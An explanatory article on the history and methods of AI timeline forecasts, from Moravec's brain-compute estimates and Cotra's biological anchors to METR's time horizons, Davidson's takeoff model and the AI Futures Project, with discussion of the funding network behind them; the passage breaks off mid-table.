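# AI Timeline Models and the Communities That Built Them

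## The main AI timeline models and who made them

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or effect, usually given as a probability distribution over years. The best-known timelines are for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, though some authors define it by a rate of economic growth instead. Others are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can, or for a narrower milestone such as the automation of programming.

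Since 2020, researchers have tried to derive AI timeline forecasts from explicit models. Most of the models people cite came from a small network of organisations and friends, mainly in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that origin has itself become controversial.

### What goes into a timeline framework and what comes out

A timeline framework is a model that turns stated inputs into a timeline. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published one of the smallest in August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It estimates the date of a milestone they call the Automated Coder, meaning AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. For the model's three inputs, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently makes engineers 2 times as fast, that the excess of this multiplier over 1 doubles every five months, and that the milestone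 arrives when the multiplier reaches 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028. With a doubling time of eight months, it would arrive in mid-2029.

Most of the older frameworks measure computing power in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, which was about 10²³ for GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020. Since better algorithms get more out of each operation, forecasters multiply training compute by that gain and call the product effective compute. They then estimate how much effective compute TAI would need and, from how fast the supply is growing, the year when that much will be available. If TAI needs effective compute twelve orders of magnitude (factors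 of ten) above the present supply, the wait is 12 years with tenfold annual growth and about 20 with fourfold growth.

Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so authors usually give each one a range, run the calculation many times with different draws, and report the spread of answers. They can summarise that spread in two ways that readers often confuse. A median year is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event as likely as not to have happened. A probability by a given year is a single point on the curve, and the median does not fix it. The three authors' overall forecasts for the Automated Coder in August 2026 show how far the two can come apart:

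| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by (median) | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Halstead agree on the odds that the milestone will arrive by January 2027, but the dates by which they are 90% sure it will have arrived are nearly twenty years apart. Lifland gives it a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, so two journalists could quote different dates and both report the forecast accurately.

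A model's output can also differ from its author's opinion. An earlier model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, but Lifland's median was 2030 because Lifland expected the model to contain unknown mistakes. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, where all three work, decided to make its forecasts conditional on progress being as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

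### METR's time horizon

Several recent forecasts lean on a measurement by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined an AI model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. They collected 170 tasks, nearly all in software and machine learning, that ranged from one-second steps to jobs of 30 hours, and timed skilled people on most of them. They then ran each AI model about eight times per task and fitted a curve to its chance of success:

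p = σ(β (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the time horizon. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. Over those six years it doubled about every seven months.

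Despite its misleading name, a time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI system can run unattended, and agents usually finish much faster than the humans did. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do a professional's working day, because the human times come from people new to the problem. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on some of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Succeeding "half the time" is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks near that length, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

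In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the curve from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal multiples of the horizon may therefore not be equal steps in ability, which is a problem for forecasts that extrapolate a doubling time.

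By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for the tasks, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new version on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds far longer tasks and some that call for judgment, as Newsroom America describes in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

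### The organisations

Open Philanthropy has been the largest funder of AI safety work. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). It entered AI safety in 2015 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving 2025). It also employed researchers, and three of them, Joe Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, wrote the reports that dominated AI timeline modeling in the early 2020s. When it introduced its staff's writings on AI, Open Philanthropy said that it had no institutional view and that its staff and grantees often disagreed.

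Epoch AI is a nonprofit that gathers data on computing power, spending and algorithms, and uses the data to build models. Open Philanthropy has supported it since June 2022 and is by far its largest listed donor. Epoch also does paid work for AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) gets most of its funding from donations. It takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models.

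The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit led by Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It runs on donations and grants, according to EA Crux Project's *AI Futures Project*. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*).

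The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped found, studies forecasting. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which brought together subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts).

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is older than all of these. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, under another name, and it became an early centre of worry about losing control of AI. Yudkowsky has mostly been a critic of timeline models, and thought their dates were too late.

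Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning also gave rise to the rationalist community, which gathers on the web forum LessWrong and values explicit probabilities. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. The two communities overlap a great deal, and much of the debate about timelines takes place on their forums. Open Philanthropy has also paid for some of effective altruism's growth. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the effective altruism community among the causes Open Philanthropy has supported.

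People move easily between these organizations. Cotra, who wrote Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast, the biological anchors report, now works at METR, as she mentions in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI and started the group inside the Alignment Research Center, led by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. METR became a separate nonprofit in December 2023, according to Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, now on METR's staff, co-wrote the AI Futures Project's July 2026 policy plan.

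Timeline modelers use each other's ideas and data. Kwa and colleagues credit the time-horizon idea to the researcher Richard Ngo and note similar concepts in Carlsmith's and Cotra's reports. The AI Futures Project then used METR's horizons as an input to its own model. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a simplified version of that model, which a METR researcher published that month.

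### The main frameworks, 2020 to 2026

The forecasts have moved quickly. Cotra's 2020 report put the median in the early 2050s, and by 2022 Cotra had moved it to 2040, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Between December 2025 and March 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August 2026 it was November 2027.

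In the newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Roughly, AI reaches this level when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the assessment.

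Only the last row of the table below is a current forecast. The other rows show older results as they stood at or near publication.

| Framework | Date | Author and employer | Funder | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (compute needed for TAI, by comparison with brains and evolution) | 2020 | Ajeya Cotra, Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy | TAI: median in the early 2050s |
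| Semi-informative priors (track record of other technologies) | 2021 | Tom Davidson, Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy | AGI: about 8% by 2036 |
| Compute-centric takeoff model (adds AI's own contribution to AI research) | 2023 | Tom Davidson, Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy | AGI: median 2043 |
| Direct Approach (compute needed, from the scaling of language models) | 2023 | Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI | Mainly Open Philanthropy | An upper bound on the compute TAI needs |
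| Time-horizon trend | March 2025 | Kwa and colleagues, METR | Donations | Month-long software tasks at 50% success: mid-2028 to mid-2031 |
| *AI 2027* timelines forecast | April 2025 | Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting company FutureSearch, and others | Donations and grants | Superhuman coder: December 2028 from the model, 2030 in Lifland's own view |
| AI Futures Model | December 2025 | Kokotajlo, Lifland, Halstead and Alex Kastner, AI Futures Project | Donations and grants | Automated Coder: medians of late 2029 (Kokotajlo) and early 2032 (Lifland) |
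| AI Futures Project update | November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project | Donations and grants | Superhuman AI Researcher: likely in 2027; AI able to automate all white-collar work: 35–65% before 2028 |

The last column gives years for different milestones, so they can't be compared directly. An AI that replaces programmers might arrive well before one that transforms the economy. Co-authors can also disagree. For example, FutureSearch (2025) expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other *AI 2027* forecasters did.

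### The dispute

Some critics hold that this network expected AI soon before anyone built a model, and that the expectation shaped the numbers its members then chose. Others argue that the authors made their dates too late because they wanted to look respectable to outsiders. Defenders answer that a model's origin proves little once anyone can inspect its inputs and change them. The dispute depends largely on what the authors believed beforehand (their priors) and how far the results move when someone changes the inputs or the structure, which a sensitivity analysis measures. Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence if only people who already expected AI soon chose to work on the question (a selection effect), or if many of them adopted the views of a few (a deference cascade). Open Philanthropy's money and the forecasters' ties to AI companies may also have influenced the dates. Two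 outside checks are what researchers with no connection to these circles concluded and whose forecasts have been more accurate.

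## From brain estimates to biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report belongs to a line of forecasts that is about fifty years old. All of them start from the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence. The forecaster estimates how many operations per second it would take to match the brain, then uses the falling price of computers to predict when a machine will be fast enough.

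### Estimates of the brain's speed

Hans Moravec, later a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote up a first estimate of the brain's computing power in 1974. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec doubted that they were fast enough, because they couldn't manage even simple stereoscopic vision in real time. He compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and arrived at about 10¹² operations per second, a million times the speed of the machines that AI researchers then used. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that people at the time thought this estimate horribly pessimistic.

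In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec based an estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, because its function is fairly well understood and robot-vision programs can partly imitate it. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) sets out the arithmetic. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100, or 10⁹, instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 10¹⁴. In the 1988 book, Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume, which gave 10¹³, a tenth as much.

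To get a date, Moravec also had to decide how expensive a computer to consider. The best supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the target speed, but Moravec saw no reason to use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one human when millions of people were available. Moravec instead forecast when a $1,000 computer would be fast enough, which gave the 2020s. (Critics often give the 1988 forecast as 2010, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* does, presumably meaning a supercomputer. Moravec's own account gives 2020 or 2030, for a $10,000 machine.) Moravec did not equate fast hardware with intelligence, and *Rise of the Robots* predicted that machines of this speed would start rivalling people only by 2050.

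In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed from its neural connections. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. His later book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) uses a similar figure, 10¹⁶, and has a chapter on where the software would come from.

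The philosopher Nick Bostrom used both approaches. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses (the junctions between neurons), 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Since the brain seems to contain a lot of redundancy, Bostrom took this as an upper bound and Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower one, and predicted that supercomputers would pass the lower bound between 2004 and 2008. By October 2005 the fastest one ran at 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, but no human-level AI followed. Bostrom had also offered a "wild guess" that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's learning rules well enough to copy them. In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom said the paper had presented only the case for superintelligence by 2033, and put the chance below 50%.

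Also in 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. An emulation is a working computer copy of a particular brain, so the computing it needs depends on how much biological detail the copy must include. Simulating neurons as simple spiking units would take about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, while modelling the electrical behaviour of each neuron's parts would take about 10²². Sandberg and Bostrom projected that a computer costing a million dollars could do the first by 2019 and the second by 2033.

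Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy is the most careful of these estimates. It grew out of arguments by Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of Anthropic. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith starts from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and assumes each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, far less often than Bostrom had supposed. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals across synapses per second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith judged that learning and the brain's other signalling would probably fit within the same range.

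Carlsmith gave the retina method less weight. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can, for example, anticipate movement and adapt to the light. Neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells seem to need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the retina alone, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure.

| Author and year | Basis | Operations per second | When hardware would be fast enough |
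|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | Switching operations | 10¹² | About 1984, with an effort on the scale of Apollo |
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled by neuron count | 10¹³ | 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | 2020s, for $1,000 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Synapse count, as an upper bound | 10¹⁷ | 2015 to 2024, for a top supercomputer |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Connection count | 2 × 10¹⁶ | About 2020, for $1,000 |
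| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Simulated spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019, for $1 million |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Signals across synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | No forecast |

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%. These estimates are as much opinion as measurement, and Carlsmith calls the conclusions a "subjective synthesis". Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts but warns that the way they were chosen may have favoured people sympathetic to lower numbers.

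Carlsmith had a good reason not to attach a date to his estimate. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in 2020, so if AI needed only fast enough hardware, it should already have arrived.

### What Cotra kept and what was new

The older forecasts left out the computation needed for training. A neural network learns by running repeatedly on examples while an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. One image classifier that Carlsmith mentions needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. Moravec's 1998 paper describes factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would do the learning once and copy the result into every robot. But Moravec didn't count those machines when working out the date.

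Cotra's report estimates when an AI project could get enough computation to train a "transformative model", a single model whose copies would together amount to TAI. Like earlier forecasters, Cotra used the brain's computing speed, with figures from Carlsmith, and extrapolated the price of computing. But Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a mind rather than to run one, and weighted six estimates instead of relying on one. Cotra also assumed that the requirement would fall over time as algorithms improved, and replaced Moravec's fixed $1,000 budget with a spending forecast.

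Cotra thought TAI was more likely to come from many systems working together, as many inventions did in the Industrial Revolution, than from a single giant training run. But Cotra modeled the single run because its cost could be estimated. There were arguments that the resulting date was too late and others that it was too early, so Cotra compromised by using it as a central estimate. The framework therefore depends on a judgement about what to model as well as on its numerical inputs.

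### How much compute TAI would need

The first stage estimates how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Three of the six anchors are neural network anchors, which share most of their steps.

They start with a brain that runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra then had to guess whether an artificial network would use its computation better or worse than a brain does. To do so, Cotra compared human technologies with their natural counterparts, and AI systems with animals of similar computing power. DeepMind's StarCraft player, for instance, used about as much as a honeybee and seemed about as impressive. On the strength of such comparisons Cotra made AI ten times less efficient than nature, which raised the figure to 10¹⁶. Assuming about 10 FLOP per parameter, the model would have 10¹⁵ parameters, about ten thousand times as many as GPT-3. Measurements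 of how training data grows with model size then imply this much training compute:

training compute ≈ H × 10³⁰ FLOP

H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change improved it. Cotra measured it in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person processes in a second (three or four words, when reading). Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, while a decision about running a company might take years to evaluate. H differs from METR's time horizon, which describes the length of tasks that a finished model can do.

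Nobody knew what H should be, so Cotra let it range from one second to 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) and divided that range into three equal parts on a logarithmic scale, one for each anchor. According to Epoch AI, Cotra considered the choice of H the largest source of uncertainty in the report. Much of the choice between short and long horizons is a matter of opinion.

The other three anchors use biology in different ways. The lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run. A brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds performs 10²⁴ FLOP, barely more than GPT-3's training had taken. Cotra thought this far too low, partly because technology is usually less efficient than nature and partly because somebody would probably have built TAI already if so little were enough. Cotra's judgement raised the median to about 10²⁸ FLOP, ten thousand times the biological figure.

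The evolution anchor adds up the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons. It multiplies about 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment and 10⁵ FLOP per second for each animal, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. The per-animal figure assumes that the average ancestor was about as clever as a nematode worm. The total leaves out the animals' environment, and simulating that would take far more resources than storing text for a language model to read. For this reason, one commenter on the EA Forum post *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report* was unhappy with people using this anchor as an upper bound.

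The genome anchor assumes that the model performs as much computation per second as the brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸. On this view, evolution was a search for a short set of instructions for growing a brain. Since a genome gets feedback only once in a lifetime, Cotra assumed a long horizon for this anchor.

| Anchor | What it assumes training TAI would take | Median FLOP | Weight |
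|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does up to the age of 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model, feedback within 1 to 10³ subjective seconds | 10³² | 20% or 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized model, feedback within 10³ to 10⁶ subjective seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
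| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized model, feedback within 10⁶ to 10⁹ subjective seconds | 10³⁷ | 15% or 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than every anchor suggests | – | 10% |

The medians are from Epoch AI's summary. Astral Codex Ten gives the neural network anchors as 10³⁰, 10³³ and 10³⁶, the values the formula produces at the bottom of each range. It also gives the short horizon a weight of 20% and the long one 15%, while Epoch AI reverses those weights.

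The weights record how plausible Cotra found each comparison, and no data could settle them. David Roodman reviewed an early draft in April 2020 and, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach. Averaging rival hypotheses gives some weight to each, however odd, so the combined distribution stays very wide. One reader of the review noted that several noisy measurements of a single quantity are usually combined by giving the more precise ones more weight. That produces a much narrower answer, but it's only right if the anchors are all measurements of the same quantity.

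### From compute to a year

The second stage estimates when someone could pay for that much compute, and it rests on three trends.

*Algorithmic progress.* Cotra relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress towards TAI would be slower than on a narrow, well-defined benchmark, and used a halving time of two to three years instead. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Cotra wrote that this part of the model left "massive room for judgment" and had received the least research. The halving-time estimate later proved to be the most serious mistake in the forecast.

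In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. The price of computation had recently been halving every three to four years, but Cotra had heard promising things about new chips and assumed it would return to the faster long-run trend of halving every 2.5 years. She also assumed the improvement would level off after six orders of magnitude.

*Willingness to spend.* The most expensive training run to date had cost somewhat more than $1 million. Cotra extrapolated the recent surge in spending to $1 billion in 2025, then assumed that spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's richest country. She based that limit on projects such as the Manhattan Project, but there was no evidence of how fast companies would approach it.

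Take the medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight. Suppose that the requirement halves every 2.5 years, the middle of Cotra's range, and that US GDP, about $21 trillion in 2020, grows by Cotra's 3% a year.

| Year | FLOP needed | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | FLOP that budget buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8 × 10³³ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2035 | 5 × 10³² | 6 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ |
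| 2040 | 1 × 10³² | 3 × 10¹⁹ | $180 billion | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| 2045 | 3 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10²⁰ | $440 billion (the 1% limit) | 5 × 10³¹ |

In 2025 the requirement is nearly twenty million times the compute anyone could buy. The requirement then falls while the affordable amount grows, and the two meet in 2044. With the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown measured, they would meet in about 2039, so Cotra's adjustment to the halving time delays that date by about five years. The choice of anchor matters more. By the same arithmetic, the lifetime anchor's 10²⁸ FLOP becomes affordable in 2027, and the long-horizon anchor's 10³⁷ in the mid-2050s.

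The full model uses a probability distribution for each anchor rather than a single figure, and calculates the probability that the affordable compute will be enough in each year from 2025 to 2100. The weighted average of the anchors gives a median of 2052 and a 78% chance of TAI by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Cotra also thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because regulation or other obstacles might get in the way, and too low for late ones, because researchers would probably have found a different route by then. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the 2020 estimate of the chance of TAI by 2036 as roughly 15%.

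Cotra (2020) posted the *Draft report on AI timelines* on LessWrong with a warning that the numbers were "very much in flux". One admiring commenter compared the framework's role in AI forecasting to that of climate models in climate forecasting. The commenter argued that people who disagreed with an input should change it rather than average the result with those of other methods. For example, someone who thought data was the real bottleneck could enter a higher requirement and a slower rate of improvement.

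Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, relied heavily on the report but rejected the comparison with climate models, because climate modellers try to include every major factor and Cotra had left out several that were almost certain to matter, such as how hard it is to set up training for the most important tasks. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he used the report only to rule out extreme views. He found it hard to see how anyone could put the chance of TAI by 2060 below 25%, since the largest training runs anyone could plausibly need would be affordable by then. This more modest use of the model still works if the inputs are quite wrong, but it depends on the assumption that enough compute, plus a few decades to solve the other problems, would probably be sufficient for TAI.

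### Whether the community invented the method

Moravec made his first estimate more than thirty years before LessWrong, effective altruism or Open Philanthropy existed. Those communities therefore did not invent the idea of predicting when AI will arrive by comparing computers with brains, and the idea also appealed to people who did not already share their worries.

The older forecasters had hopes of their own, though. Moravec's 1998 paper appeared in the *Journal of Transhumanism*, whose readers hoped to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Moravec affectionately called the robots that would succeed us "mind children", and in the paper he cheerfully proposes that people build arks to prepare for the rising flood of machine ability. Kurzweil's hopes were more personal. He co-wrote a 2004 book subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*, and someone who expects technology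 to defeat death has an obvious reason to want it soon.

It's harder to show that these hopes biased the estimates. Moravec's 1974 estimate implied that AI was further off than McCarthy and others believed, and each later revision raised the computing power needed to match the brain tenfold. The forecasts of computing power also held up well. Hope could more easily have influenced the next step, from fast hardware to intelligent machines. Moravec could point to vision and chess programs that had improved with faster computers, but he had no way to measure what was still missing.

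The older line of work isn't fully independent of the later community either. Bostrom thanked Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg for suggestions in his 1998 paper, and 22 years later Carlsmith thanked both for their help with the brain report. Bostrom later founded the Future of Humanity Institute, which became one of effective altruism's intellectual centres. The method was older than the organisations, but it reached Open Philanthropy through a small circle of people who knew one another.

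Even if the brain estimates Cotra drew on had fully independent origins, they would support very little of the forecast. Cotra mainly inherited an estimate of the brain's speed, which a supercomputer could already match in 2020. The three decades between the report and its median date come from the computation needed for training, the horizon lengths, the weights and the three trends. Cotra chose those numbers while working at Open Philanthropy, so a charge of bias has to be tested against them, and the fact that Moravec made the comparison earlier does not answer it. Eliezer Yudkowsky later made a more fundamental criticism, rejecting the comparison with biology itself, regardless of who made it first.

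## Models that followed biological anchors

Cotra's model assumes that AI does not affect the trends in algorithms, chip prices and spending. But AI that falls just short of transformative could presumably affect them by writing research code and helping design chips. Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, built a model that includes this effect. Researchers at Epoch AI built two more models, one that drops the comparison with brains and one that adds more economics. How much these models support Cotra's depends on which parts Davidson and the Epoch researchers worked out independently and which they borrowed.

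### Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson tried to estimate how long "takeoff" would last, which he defined as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Cognitive tasks include the mental parts of physical jobs, such as a plumber's choice of how to fix a leak, and he weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, "readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computers for the AI to replace everyone who does the task.

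The starting point is an equation for the largest training run:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software here means the gain from better algorithms. Since the three terms multiply, their growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

Davidson then had to guess how much work AI could do at each level of effective compute. His best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms, and that AI able to do 20% of them would take 10³². That is a gap of four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. He had little evidence for the size of the gap. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as big as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude, might cross the gap. He also compared brain size with IQ, which he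 admitted was a heroic extrapolation, and got an estimate of two orders of magnitude.

He first estimated how fast people would cross the gap without help from AI. In the model, investors "wake up" to AI's potential when it can readily automate about 6% of tasks. World spending on AI computation then doubles every three years, and the largest training run takes a growing share of it, up to about a tenth. Research budgets grow faster too. To turn research into progress, Davidson fitted two power laws to past data:

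software ∝ (cumulative software research)^1.25

FLOP per dollar ∝ (cumulative hardware research)^5

Each time cumulative hardware research doubles, the computation a dollar buys therefore doubles about five times. Together these trends raise effective compute by roughly half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing the gap takes about eight years.

The next step adds AI's own work. Suppose AI automates a fraction f of the tasks in some field of research. The human researchers can then concentrate on the other tasks, each of which gets 1/(1 − f) times as much labour as before. Davidson combined the tasks with what economists call a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) production function. A simplified version is:

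output = [f × a^ρ + (1 − f) × h^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a is the amount of AI work on each automated task and h is the amount of human work on each remaining one. The parameter ρ sets how well extra work on some tasks can make up for too little on others, and Davidson's best guess for it was −0.5. If AI only matches the humans' output per task, total output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). With unlimited AI labour, the human tasks become the bottleneck and the factor is 1/(1 − f)³. Automating half the tasks would therefore multiply research output by 2 to 8, and automating a fifth would multiply it by 1.25 to 2.

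The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists three of these functions in the full model, for hardware research, software research and the production of goods and services. The model also includes inputs that neither humans nor AI can replace, such as machinery, or the computers on which software researchers run their experiments. At each time step, the size of the largest training run determines how many tasks AI can do. AI's work then speeds up research and economic growth, which makes the next run larger.

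The exponent of 1.25 becomes crucial once AI does all the software research. If better software increases AI research labour in proportion, each doubling of software takes less time than the last when the exponent is above 1, and more time when it is below 1. Davidson thought it more likely than not that doublings would keep getting faster after AGI, though a shortage of computers for experiments might prevent this. He expected superintelligence less than a year after AGI.

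But 1.25 is only a little above 1, and the evidence for it was weak. Davidson got it by comparing the growth of software with a "shaky" estimate of the growth of research spending. Following Cotra, he assumed that the software relevant to AGI was doubling only every 2.5 years, although he wrote elsewhere in the report that AI software was doubling about once a year. With a one-year doubling time, the same calculation gives an exponent of about 3.

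### How long takeoff lasts and when it ends

In the full model, takeoff lasts about twelve years without AI's contribution and about five with it. The twelve-year figure is longer than the simple calculation's because the full model includes more bottlenecks. Both figures use Davidson's best guess for every input. Epoch AI coded the model, as it explains in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, and also ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than twelve years. The median is shorter than the five-year best-guess figure partly because many of the simulations had smaller gaps between today's AI and AGI. If AGI needs little compute, that gap can't be as large as four orders of magnitude.

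The model's median year for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, with a 10% chance by 2029 and at least a 10% chance that it would not happen before 2100. Davidson's own median for the length of takeoff was three years, the same as the model's, but he thought very fast and very slow takeoffs were both more likely than the model's results implied, because progress might jump suddenly and organisations might take longer to adopt AI than the model allows.

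Davidson put the corresponding median for biological anchors at 2053, so his changes moved the date forward by ten years. A comparison of the two models for three possible training requirements shows that the difference grows when AGI is harder to build:

| FLOP to train AGI with 2020 algorithms | Gap between 20% and 100% of tasks | Biological anchors | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
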